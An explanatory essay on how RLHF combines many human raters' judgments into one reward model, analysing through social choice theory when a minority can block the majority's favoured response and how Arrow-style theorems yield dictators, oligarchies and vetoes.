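# Veto power in aggregating many raters' preferences into one reward signal

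## How do many raters' judgments become one reward, and what would a veto be?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. These people, called raters, compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use the judgments to fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a single number, and then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. Developers also train models on automatic checks, such as a program that tests whether a sum is right, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that no such check exists for whether a story is engaging. Human raters matter most where answers can't be checked automatically, which is also where they have the most room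 to disagree.

A single number per response cannot represent both sides of a disagreement. If six raters like a response and four object to it, the fitted number depends on how the developers combine their judgments. Some methods follow the majority, while others let a few raters, or even one, keep a response from ranking first. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has precise terms for this kind of power, including "veto".

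### One prompt, ten raters

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to fast for five days, and the developers sample three responses from the model. Response A bluntly says yes, for a healthy adult. Response B gives the same facts but hedges them and lists people who should not try it. Response C refuses to answer and sends the user to a doctor. Ten raters rank the three responses. Six value a straight answer and rank A over B over C. The other four think a bare yes could hurt someone and prefer the refusal to it, so they rank B over C over A. The list of all ten rankings is the profile for this prompt.

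Raters usually see two responses at a time, so the developers receive a set of counts. The table gives these counts for this case and for a variant in which nine raters hold the first ranking and one holds the second.

| Pair | Six and four | Nine and one |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6–4 | 9–1 |
| A against C | 6–4 | 9–1 |
| B against C | 10–0 | 10–0 |

Real data are much patchier. Voters in an election typically all rank the same fixed list of candidates. In RLHF, each rater sees a small part of an endless supply of prompts and responses, with no guarantee about which rater judges what (Dai and Fleisig, 2024, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*). The reward model must also score responses that no rater has read.

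### From counts to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry fit, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one response to the other. In notation close to that of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the assumption reads:

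P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses to it, and r(x, y) is the score of response y. The left side is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y′. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any gap between the two scores, positive or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding five points to every score changes nothing, because only gaps matter. If we consider each split on its own, A needs a lead of about 0.41 to reproduce the 6–4 split between A and B, a 9–1 split needs a lead of about 2.2, and no finite lead is large enough for a 10–0 split. In the 10–0 case, only the other comparisons or a penalty on extreme scores can keep the gap finite.

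Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable, which is the same as making this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = Σ log( 1 + exp( −[ r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ] ) )

The sum runs over the whole dataset. Each entry records a prompt x, the response y⁺ that a rater preferred and the response y⁻ that the rater rejected, but not who the rater was. θ stands for the adjustable parameters of r, typically the weights of a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. An entry adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The loss is therefore large when r contradicts a rater by a wide margin, while widening a lead that the preferred response already has reduces the loss only a little.

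The developers then train the language model itself. Writing π(y | x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x, they adjust π to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from π_base, the model before this stage, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. A larger β weakens the penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, each response would have a probability proportional to π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)). A reward lead of 0.41 would then multiply the odds of one response against another by 1.5 when β is 1, and by about 58 when β is 10. Halpern and colleagues conclude that mistakes that look minor in the reward can grow large in the trained model. When raters split 6–4, users may therefore almost never see the response the minority preferred, even if it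 scored only slightly lower.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, the best-known alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with a loss of the same form. It still combines the raters' judgments, but without an intermediate score that anyone can inspect.

### Where the raters are combined

Developers can combine raters' judgments on each item before fitting a reward model, combine them during fitting, or fit several models and merge them afterward. Many pipelines do more than one of these.

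Combining on each item means asking several raters about the same pair and keeping one verdict. The simplest method is a majority vote, which turns a 6–4 split and a 10–0 split into the same training label. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this on purpose, on the view that the size of the split is noise. For the preference dataset that Wang and colleagues built at Nvidia, three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is). The team kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the item if those three differed by more than 2, and otherwise averaged and rounded them. If five raters give 3, 3, 2, −3 and −3, the rule keeps the first three and records the second response as "much better". The two raters who felt just as strongly the other way have no effect on the label. Wang and colleagues report agreement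 of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they credit the filtering for part of it.

Their procedure also gives each rater something close to a veto. If one rater marks both responses as invalid, the item drops out of the dataset, whatever the others think. But this power doesn't give the rater any say over which response scores higher.

Where developers do not vote item by item, the loss itself does the combining. Suppose n raters judge the same pair and k of them prefer y. Their entries add up to

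−[ k · log p + (n − k) · log(1 − p) ], where p = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

and if the two scores are free to move, this sum is smallest when p equals k/n. The fit behaves as if someone had first averaged the raters and then trained on the average. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, traced this through published pipelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and found the same pattern in all of them: no explicit step for combining raters, and a training process that in effect averages them. They also found that these pipelines collect graded answers and then reduce them to a direction, with near-ties dropped or counted as half. In the fasting example, a rater who thinks the blunt answer dangerous weighs exactly as much against it as one who finds its tone a little curt.

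This averaging also combines judgments from raters who never saw the same pair, because one set of parameters, θ, produces every score. A rater's verdict on a question about fasting can therefore shift the scores of answers about medication that other raters judged.

The remaining option is to fit a separate reward model for each rater or group of raters and merge their scores afterwards. A weighted average lets a large group outweigh a small one, while taking the lowest score lets the group that likes a response least determine its reward. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists several recent methods that similarly model groups of raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey by statisticians, leaves open whether the target should be an average, one subgroup's score, a personalised score or some robust compromise. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes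 a related technique, jury learning, which predicts the judgment of each rater in a dataset. The developer has to set the weights explicitly by choosing which people decide the output and in what proportions.

### When disagreement is more than noise

The Bradley-Terry fit began as a way to measure one hidden quantity from unreliable observations. On that reading, all ten raters are trying to judge how good response A is, and the four who mark it down are mistaken. Another thousand raters would bring the estimate closer to the truth, and the four would have no grounds for complaint, because the fit corrects their errors along with everyone else's.

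Suppose instead that the four sincerely disagree with the six. The four hold that an answer which gets one reader in a thousand into trouble is a bad answer, and the six hold that adults can look after themselves. Another thousand raters from the same population would then split roughly 600 to 400. More data would measure the split more precisely but not remove it. The scores still have to put A above B, below it or level with it, and further measurement can't settle which. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, conclude that fitting a reward to people who differ amounts to combining their preferences by an opaque and possibly flawed rule, whether or not the developers think of it as a rule.

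It is unclear how much of the disagreement is of this second kind. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a dataset in which four raters judged every pair of responses, mostly to open-ended requests from real users. After setting aside the cases where all the raters saw a tie or only a slight difference, it found that raters disagreed over which response was better in about 39% of pairs. That is too many to dismiss as misclicks, but the figure includes more than value conflicts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from stable preferences, through weak ones that the wording of the task helps to create, to clicks with no preference behind them. Some unknown part of the 39% comes from such clicks.

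How judgments should be combined also depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for; they may supply evidence, about facts or about what a community thinks; or they may have authority, as a representative body whose judgments count because of who they are. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 used raters in the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out many candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In such a project, a rater who disagrees with the developers has made a mistake. A majority vote is defensible when raters supply evidence about a plain fact, but when the question is what a community finds acceptable, developers need to learn how opinion is split, and a majority vote discards that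 information. When raters have authority, the method of combining their judgments needs a moral defence. The loss function is the same in every case, so a pipeline can override a minority that its developers meant to represent.

### What a method of combining can promise

Every reward model yields a collective ranking, from highest score to lowest, with equal scores tied. Theorists judge an aggregation method by the conditions this ranking meets for every possible profile of raters' preferences.

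Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires x to get a higher reward than y whenever every rater prefers x to y. In the fasting example, it requires B to score above C but doesn't determine where A ranks.

Independence requires the collective ranking of two responses to depend only on how raters rank those two. Suppose the four dissenters come to think the refusal useless and switch to B over A over C. No rater has changed sides between A and B, where the count is still 6–4, so a method that satisfies independence must order A and B as before. The Bradley-Terry fit violates independence because, under ideal conditions, it ranks responses by their Borda scores (the average share of raters who prefer a response to another drawn from the comparison set), and those scores depend on where the dissenters put C. But requiring independence is very restrictive. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday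 and Kelley, 2021) restates Kenneth Arrow's 1951 result that, with three or more responses, only a dictatorship satisfies both independence and unanimity while producing a ranking for every possible combination of raters' rankings.

Deciding each pair by majority vote, a seemingly obvious way to get independence, can produce a Condorcet cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which a third of a group prefers x to y to z, a third y to z to x, and a third z to x to y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x. No scores can reproduce these majorities, because r(x) would have to exceed r(y), r(y) exceed r(z), and r(z) exceed r(x). Any method that assigns scores must therefore depart from at least one of the majorities, and methods differ in which. Conitzer and colleagues show a profile of 23 rankings with such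 a cycle for which three standard voting methods choose three different winners. The ten fasting raters produce no cycle in either the main case or the variant.

### Vetoes, blocking power and influence

A rater holds a pairwise veto if the collective ranking never puts y strictly above x when that rater strictly prefers x to y. The ranking can still tie x and y, so the veto keeps y from ranking above x but doesn't guarantee that x ranks above y.

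A group of raters is decisive if the collective ranking places x strictly above y whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) distinguishes groups that are decisive on one pair from groups that are decisive on every pair; without qualification, "decisive" means on every pair. A dictator is a single rater who is decisive on every pair of responses. An oligarchy is a decisive group in which each member also holds a pairwise veto. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, Gibbard (2014) called this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the rule that let one deputy halt the old Polish parliament. When the group agrees on an issue, its preference becomes the collective preference, and when its members disagree, the result is collective indifference.

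Vetoes on both sides of a dispute soon conflict. If one rater among the six and one among the four each have a veto, A must score the same as both B and C. The rater from the six puts A first, so neither B nor C may score strictly above A, and the rater from the four puts A last, so A may not score strictly above B or C. B and C must then score the same, although all ten raters prefer B to C. A reward model that respects unanimity therefore cannot grant both vetoes. Committees can avoid this conflict by leaving disputed pairs unranked. Holliday and Kelley mention one such rule, which places x at least level with y only if every member does, and so gives everyone a veto. They think it reasonable for some small committees but impractical for large bodies. A reward model cannot leave pairs unranked, because it scores options with numbers and any two numbers can be compared.

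Blocking power is the ability of a group of raters to keep a response from receiving the highest reward. A pairwise veto applies to every pair of responses, while blocking power concerns only the top place, which matters most once training pushes the language model hard towards high scores. A group can have blocking power even if none of its members holds a veto. For example, the four raters who rank A below even the refusal might pull A's score below B's if the method takes into account how low they rank it. Whether they succeed may also depend on how the other raters rank the responses. A claim about blocking power must therefore either specify the other raters' rankings or hold whatever those rankings are, as a pairwise veto does by definition.

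Influence alone is weaker than any of this. If nine raters split 5–4 under majority rule, any one of the five could flip the result by changing sides. Each of them is therefore pivotal, but none has a veto, because the other eight could outvote that rater. Removing a few labels can also flip a close result. In the fasting data, removing three of the six labels favoring A changes the count between A and B from 6–4 to 3–4. This fragility is a good reason to worry about careless or hostile raters, but it depends on the count being close, whereas a veto holds however lopsided the count is.

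Among the ten raters, the four who rank A last have blocking power if they can keep it from getting the highest reward even though the other six rank it first. In the variant, a single rater has blocking power if that rater can do the same against the other nine.

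## Does the usual reward model let a minority block the majority's favourite?

In the fasting example, the minority does block the majority's favourite. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to every comparison, with no constraint on the scores, gives the highest reward to the hedged answer, B, although six of the ten raters rank the blunt answer, A, first. In the nine-and-one variant, the single dissenter does not block A. One theorem explains both outcomes and also shows that the minority needed to block a response can shrink as developers compare more responses.

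### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

The theorem assumes an idealised case with one prompt and m responses, where the developers know the exact share P(y ≻ z) of raters who prefer y to z for every pair. They weight all pairs equally and let the fitted reward r(y) of each response be any number. The Borda score of a response is the average of its m − 1 shares against the other responses, and the theorem states that r(y) > r(y′) exactly when y has the higher Borda score.

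The proof starts from the loss that the raters' judgments of one pair, y and z, add up to, divided by the number of raters. If r(y) rises slightly, this quantity changes at the rate σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y ≻ z), which is the share of raters the fit predicts for y minus the share y actually has. At the minimum of the whole loss, no small change in r(y) can help, so these differences must cancel over all of y's opponents:

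Σ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ P(y ≻ z), summing over every z other than y

So each response's predicted average win rate equals its true one, which is its Borda score. Adding ½ to both sides, to count a tie between y and itself, turns the left side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all m responses z. The function f is the same for every response, and it increases with t because each term does. A response with a higher reward score therefore has a higher Borda score, and vice versa.

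The argument still holds with a penalty on large scores, because the penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left side, and this term also rises with r(y).

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity at the centre of the proof to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating tournament players, and describe several rediscoveries, including one by Bradley and Terry. Those early versions assumed that some set of scores reproduces every split exactly. By their account, Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) came closest to the modern statement in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the identity for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treating the rater's identity as one of several unobserved influences on the data. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results.

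For the six-and-four profile, the Borda scores are:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

Solving the equations above puts B about 0.31 ahead of A, and A about 1.24 ahead of C. Those gaps imply the following predictions.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

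The fitted reward model matches each response's average win rate but gets the win rate within every pair wrong. It ranks B above A, even though raters prefer A by 6–4, because B's unanimous win over the refusal raises B's average. B's lead in reward is small, but if β is 10, it multiplies the odds of B against A by about 21 in the trained language model. In the nine-and-one variant, A's average win rate is 0.9 and B's is only 0.55, so A still ranks first.

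### How small a minority can block

Suppose a share s of the raters rank A last, the rest rank it first, and all raters agree on the order of the other responses, with B at the top. Then a share 1 − s of the raters prefer A to each other response. A share s prefer B to A, and all raters prefer B to each of the remaining m − 2 responses.

Borda(A) = 1 − s

Borda(B) = (s + m − 2) / (m − 1)

Multiplying both by m − 1 and rearranging shows that B is ahead exactly when s > 1/m. With three responses, the minority must exceed a third, so four raters in ten can block A but one in ten can't. With ten responses, one dissenter in ten produces a tie at 0.90. With eleven, that dissenter blocks A, by 0.91 to 0.90. Every rater prefers B to each response added below it, while the dissenter prefers each added response to A. A minority smaller than 1/m can't block A if all the other raters rank A first, because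 no rival of A could score higher than B does here.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's InstructGPT team as asking each rater to rank four to nine responses to a prompt. If a large pool of raters had ranked each set, the threshold would have been between a quarter and a ninth.

Whether a minority can block A depends on how low it ranks A as well as on its size. If the dissenters put j responses above A, the same calculation shows that they must make up more than 1/(j + 1) of the raters to block it. Dissenters who only swap A and B have j = 1, so they need more than half. If the four in the fasting example really thought the refusal was the worst answer, honest rankings would have A beat B by 0.8 to 0.7, but the four could still block A by pretending to prefer the refusal to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use established results on voting to make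 the general point that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Whether these minorities can block A depends on the other raters' rankings, and in particular on those raters agreeing that B is second best. To block A whatever the others do, a group needs more than half of the raters. A group that large can rank A last, which puts A's score below ½. The average Borda score is always ½, so some other response must score higher than A. If the group has less than half of the raters, the others can make A win however the group votes. One outsider reverses each member's ranking, so that each pair adds the same amount to every response, and the remaining outsiders rank A first. If the group has exactly half, the outsiders can still force a tie for first place. None of this depends on m.

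Being able to block a response doesn't mean a minority can promote one. If a minority ranks a response first and everyone else ranks it last, the response's Borda score equals the minority's share of the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to offer less of that information, even if the students who need it rank it first.

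People disagree about whether the 1/m threshold is a fault. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda scores as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and they relay the standard complaint that this rewards blandness. The economist Eric Maskin, in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, defends letting other options affect the result. He argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it rules out taking account of how strongly people feel, and that only the Borda rule satisfies a weaker version together with several familiar conditions. On that view, a rater who ranks even the refusal above A shows a stronger objection to A than a rater who ranks A second. This is plausible when the responses ranked in between are really different, but developers usually sample responses from a language model, and those can be near-duplicates.

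### Near-copies change the threshold

Suppose the model produces nine refusals that differ only in wording. The one dissenter in the nine-and-one variant ranks all nine above A, so A now has ten responses above it in that rater's ranking instead of two. This is enough to block A, even though the dissenter feels no more strongly about it than before.

Copies of A or B have the opposite effect. Let a and b be the shares of the compared responses that are versions of A and of B, and assume that raters split evenly between versions of the same answer. Counting each response's comparison with itself as a draw, the scores become:

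Borda(A) = a/2 + (1 − a)(1 − s)

Borda(B) = b/2 + a·s + (1 − a − b)

B is ahead when s > (a + b)/2, so the minority must be larger than half the combined share of A and B among the compared responses. When there is only one version of each response, this threshold is again 1/m.

| Responses compared | Minority must exceed | Four in ten | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each of A, B and C | 33.3% | blocks A | fails |
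| Four versions of A, one B, one C | 41.7% | fails | fails |
| One A, four versions of B, one C | 41.7% | fails | fails |
| One A, one B, nine versions of C | 9.1% | blocks A | blocks A |

The raters hold the same views in every row, so the changes in who prevails come only from the sampling. The threshold is therefore a by-product of the sampling, whereas the entitlement in the proportional veto core is meant to match a group's blocking power to its size.

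In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) try to remove this dependence. They call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and barely changes the other scores. They prove that the standard fit lacks this property, even with a penalty on large scores. They instead weight responses by how unusual they are. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and the weight w(y) of a response y is the fraction of that space closer to y than to any other response in the data. The new loss multiplies each comparison of y with z by w(y) · w(z).

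Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights on a square with responses at three of its corners, which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response splits that response's region in two, so the original keeps 0.025 and the copy gets about 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. They prove that the reweighted fit is robust to approximate clones and that it ranks responses by a weighted win rate, in which beating an unusual response counts for more than beating one that resembles many others. In the threshold above, the weights of A and B replace a and b. Nine refusals that share a third of the space count as a third of the comparisons, as would any other number of refusals sharing that space. The reweighting therefore makes the minority's blocking power less sensitive to near-copies, but the minority can still block the majority's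 favourite.

The proof assumes that the data contain every pair and reproduce the population's true split on each. It also assumes that raters' rewards change gradually across the space, so that everyone judges two very similar texts similarly. I would worry less about this second assumption for a reworded refusal than for A and B. A bare yes and a hedged yes could share most of their words, yet all ten raters prefer the hedged yes to the refusal and only six prefer the bare one. If the similarity measure places A and B close together, they get little combined weight and a small minority can block A, so the choice of measure helps set the threshold for blocking.

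Procaccia and colleagues tried both fits on the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art under the standard fit, while the reweighted rewards stayed roughly the same. The test shows that the problem can arise with real text, although the raters were simulated. The researchers acknowledge that how often it arises is an open question.

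### Settling each pair by majority first

The answer changes if developers take a majority vote on each pair and train on the results, as many do. If no vote is tied, every share P(y ≻ z) becomes 1 or 0 and the theorem still applies, but its average is now the fraction of head-to-head majority votes that a response wins. Ranking responses by that fraction is called the Copeland rule.

A response that more than half the raters rank first wins the majority vote against every other response, so no minority can block it, and adding near-copies of the refusal doesn't change this. In the six-and-four profile, A scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C, the refusal, scores 0. A minority also can't block a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, even if few raters rank it first. The drawback is that the four dissenters' strong objection to A now has no effect, and B's unanimous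 win over the refusal counts for no more than A's 6–4 win over B.

Xiao and colleagues prove this result for reward models and show that, when every rater supplies a full ranking, the majority-relabelled fit also respects unanimity. However, their loss has no penalty on large scores, so when one response wins every vote, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises. In that case the ranking is defined only as a limit unless developers add a penalty.

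Xiao and colleagues also prove that the ordinary fit ranks a Condorcet winner first if exactly one rater judges each pair, which they assume because a second opinion doubles the cost. They offer this result as an explanation of why RLHF works well. But the result concerns the winner according to the recorded labels, where each "majority" is one person. Suppose that developers draw a rater at random from the ten for each of the three fasting comparisons. The labels put A first 36% of the time and B first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% they form a cycle, and the fit gives all three responses the same score, although every rater prefers B to C. Xiao and colleagues also prove that unanimity can fail under this labelling scheme. And a reward model trained on thousands of similar prompts will tend to pool these single labels into shares again, which brings back something like Borda scores.

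Could a different loss follow majorities without anyone counting votes first? An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose two that work on individual labels. Both limit how much a wide gap between scores can matter. In the notation of the Bradley-Terry loss, the simpler of the two adds

σ( −[ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ] / τ )

for each label. As τ shrinks towards zero, this approaches 1 if the scores contradict the rater and 0 if they agree, so the total approaches a count of contradicted labels. The ranking that contradicts the fewest is the choice of the Kemeny rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first. Among the ten fasting raters, A over B over C contradicts 8 of the 30 pairwise judgments, while swapping A and B raises the count to 10. An and colleagues prove that, as τ goes to zero, any ranking that the best-fitting scores settle on contradicts as few labels as the reward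 model is able to achieve. Under that loss, the four could not block A.

The proofs cover less for the other loss, a smoothed version of Copeland. One shows that the best score gap on a single pair favours the majority's choice, but An and colleagues note that the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit does this too. Another shows that a smoothed count of each response's wins and losses under given scores approaches the exact count. Neither proves that the scores which minimise the loss over all pairs together rank responses by the Copeland rule, and I doubt that they do in general. If the smoothing vanishes and the penalty becomes negligible, the expected loss turns into the same count of contradicted labels as before, which suggests a Kemeny ranking instead. The difference doesn't matter for a majority's favourite, since both rules put it first.

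The experiments in *Differential Voting* used five, seven or nine made-up alternatives with one free number each, and no language model. In these tests, the standard fit frequently failed to pick the Condorcet winner, while the smoothed Kemeny loss always picked it. An and colleagues make no claim about whether training would reach the best scores in a full-sized reward model. Neither of their losses is convex, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, so training could settle in a poor local minimum. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn more generally that soft constraints may fail silently. A loss that matches a voting rule only in the limit seems a good candidate for this kind of failure.

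### Outside the idealised case

Real datasets include some pairs more often than others. If developers compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with the refusal, A's 6–4 win over B outweighs B's unanimous win over the refusal, and the fitted model ranks A first. If they compare A with B less often than the other pairs, B's lead grows. So the choice of which pairs to show raters can settle a case like this one, and developers may make that choice for reasons unrelated to whose preference should prevail.

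Careless raters are less likely to change the result. If every rater clicks the wrong response at the same fixed rate, all the shares move proportionally towards one half and the order of the Borda scores stays the same. Errors that depend on the pair, such as more slips when both responses are long, can change the order.

Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because all scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that a reward model restricted in this way can rank a response below one that every rater likes less. The 1/m threshold is exact only when the model is fitted without such constraints.

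Finally, the language model can still give a response that doesn't have the highest reward. B's lead of 0.31 multiplies its odds against A by only about 1.4 when β is 1. If the model was ten times as likely to give the blunt answer as the hedged one before this stage of training, it will still be about seven times as likely to do so afterwards.

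## Do the theorems of social choice force a veto?

The theorems force a veto, or something stronger, on any method that satisfies independence and unanimity and, for every profile, ranks x above z whenever it ranks x above y and y above z. The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't satisfy independence, so it doesn't have to have a dictator. In the fasting example, the four raters were able to block the blunt answer because of the Borda scores. But to guarantee independence and unanimity for every profile, developers would have to give one rater control of the ranking or accept a result that can't be represented by a score for each response.

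Theorists spent decades trying to soften Arrow's theorem, mostly by requiring less order in the collective ranking. Baigent's *Twitching Weak Dictators* (1987) reports that these attempts replace dictators with vetoers and oligarchies, and that they almost always keep Arrow's independence condition.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems concern a finite pool of raters and at least three responses. Each rater ranks all the responses, possibly with ties. The method must satisfy independence and unanimity. It must also have an unrestricted domain, meaning that it gives a result for every possible combination of rankings. Three responses can be ranked in 13 ways if ties count, so ten raters can produce 13¹⁰ combinations, or about 138 billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow required an unrestricted domain because people choose a method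 before they know what anyone prefers. Developers are in the same position when they write their training code before any rater has started work.

In the collective ranking, x ≽ y means that x ranks at least as high as y, and x ≻ y means that x ranks strictly higher. The ranking is complete if x ≽ y or y ≽ x for every pair x and y. A relation is transitive if it holds between x and z whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z.

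| Demand on the collective ranking | Who gains power |
|---|---|
| Complete, and ≽ is transitive | A dictator |
| Complete, and ≻ is transitive | An oligarchy whose disputes become ties |
| ≽ is transitive, but some pairs may stay unranked | An oligarchy whose disputes stay unranked |
| Complete, and ≻ never runs in a circle | A rater with a pairwise veto, under further conditions |

### How power ends up with one rater

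Arrow's theorem has the strictest of these requirements, a full ranking that allows ties. A standard proof first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has that power over every pair, and then that some smaller part of the group has it too. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, uses Sen's names for the two steps, "field expansion" and "group contraction".

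Suppose the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the members of a group prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Take a third response, z, and a profile in which the members rank x over y over z. Everyone else puts y above both x and z, and may order those two in any way. By assumption, x ranks above y. Unanimity puts y above z, so by transitivity x ranks above z. The outsiders could have ranked x and z either way, and by independence the position of y does not affect that pair. The group is therefore decisive on x against z. If every rater instead ranks z above x, the same reasoning makes the group decisive on z against y. Repeating these two steps shows that the group is decisive on every pair, in both directions.

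The next step shrinks the decisive group to one rater. By unanimity, the ten fasting raters are decisive together. Suppose the six rank A over B over C, as before, but the four rank C over A over B. All ten prefer A to B, so A ranks above B. The six and the four disagree about A and C. If A ranks above C, the six have prevailed against everyone else on one pair, so by the spreading argument they are decisive on all pairs. Otherwise C ranks at least level with A, and therefore above B. Only the four prefer C to B, so they are decisive by the same argument. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Splitting that group again in the same way, with everyone outside it ranking B over C over A, produces a still smaller decisive group, and repeating this leaves one rater.

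The proof doesn't show which rater this is, because that depends on the method. It also doesn't rely on ties. *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) proves the theorem for strict rankings only, which is close to the case of a reward model, since fitted scores rarely tie exactly. In that setting, the collective ranking in every profile matches some rater's own, and no rater who ranks the responses differently can change it alone.

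If ties are possible, Arrow's theorem leaves open what happens when the dictator is indifferent. *Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann, 2006) settles this by extending unanimity to ties, so that x must rank at least as high as y if every rater finds x at least as good as y. The method then follows a fixed list of raters. The first on the list decides, the second decides wherever the first is indifferent, and so on.

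A dictator in Arrow's sense is someone whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whether or not that person has any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three in which one member always copies a neighbour. Under majority rule those two always prevail, so the copier counts as a dictator although he only follows. An unrestricted domain rules out this harmless case because it includes profiles in which the dictator disagrees with everyone else and still prevails.

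### What a looser ranking allows

The shrinking step relied on the rule that if C is tied with A, and A ranks above B, then C ranks above B. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed that collective ties need not carry over in this way, and Gibbard worked out what follows if only strict preference has to be transitive. This weaker requirement has practical appeal for developers who want to split many responses into batches, pick the best from each and then choose among the picks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Plott's work shows that the final choice doesn't depend on the batches if the ranking is complete and strict preference is transitive.

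Gibbard found that every such method is an oligarchy. The spreading step still works because it used only strict preferences. Weymark then considers the smallest decisive group and supposes that some of its members prefer x to y but the method puts y above x. Weymark adds a response w. Those members rank x over w over y, the group's other members rank w below both x and y, and everyone outside the group prefers w to y. The whole group prefers x to w, so the method ranks x above w and therefore also y above w. But only the group's other members prefer y to w, so they are decisive by themselves, which contradicts the assumption that the group was the smallest decisive one. The method therefore can't put y above x if any member of the group prefers x to y, so every member holds a pairwise veto.

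If the method must also treat all raters alike, the oligarchy has to be the entire pool, and one dissenter can force a tie. Ten raters who ranked responses at random would all agree on a given pair only once in 512 times. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, quote Gibbard as calling an oligarchy of this kind "a terrible way to govern a large group". A large oligarchy can hardly decide anything, and giving vetoes to only a few raters would be undemocratic.

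In the fasting example, if everyone has a veto, B ranks above C because everyone prefers it, and A ties with both. This rules out C, the refusal. A and B both remain unbeaten, so neither side can put its favourite alone at the top.

Weymark kept ≽ fully transitive and gave up completeness. The result is again an oligarchy, but when two of its members disagree about two responses, those responses go unranked. If no rater is indifferent between any two responses, the unbeaten responses are the same as in Gibbard's version, so A and B would again remain in the fasting example. An oligarchy's members need not have equal power. In one of Eisermann's examples, the first two of three raters decide together. If the second is indifferent, the first decides alone, but if the first is indifferent, the second needs the third to agree.

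The weakest requirement is that strict preference has no cycles, which is enough to guarantee an unbeaten response in any finite set. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that a veto can follow even from this. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) restates their result with an added condition called positive responsiveness. If x is at least level with y and some rater then moves in favour of x, with nobody moving the other way, x must come out strictly above y. Someone in a pool like the ten fasting raters must then hold a pairwise veto. Positive responsiveness is a strong condition for a large pool, because a single changed mind among ten thousand would have to break any tie.

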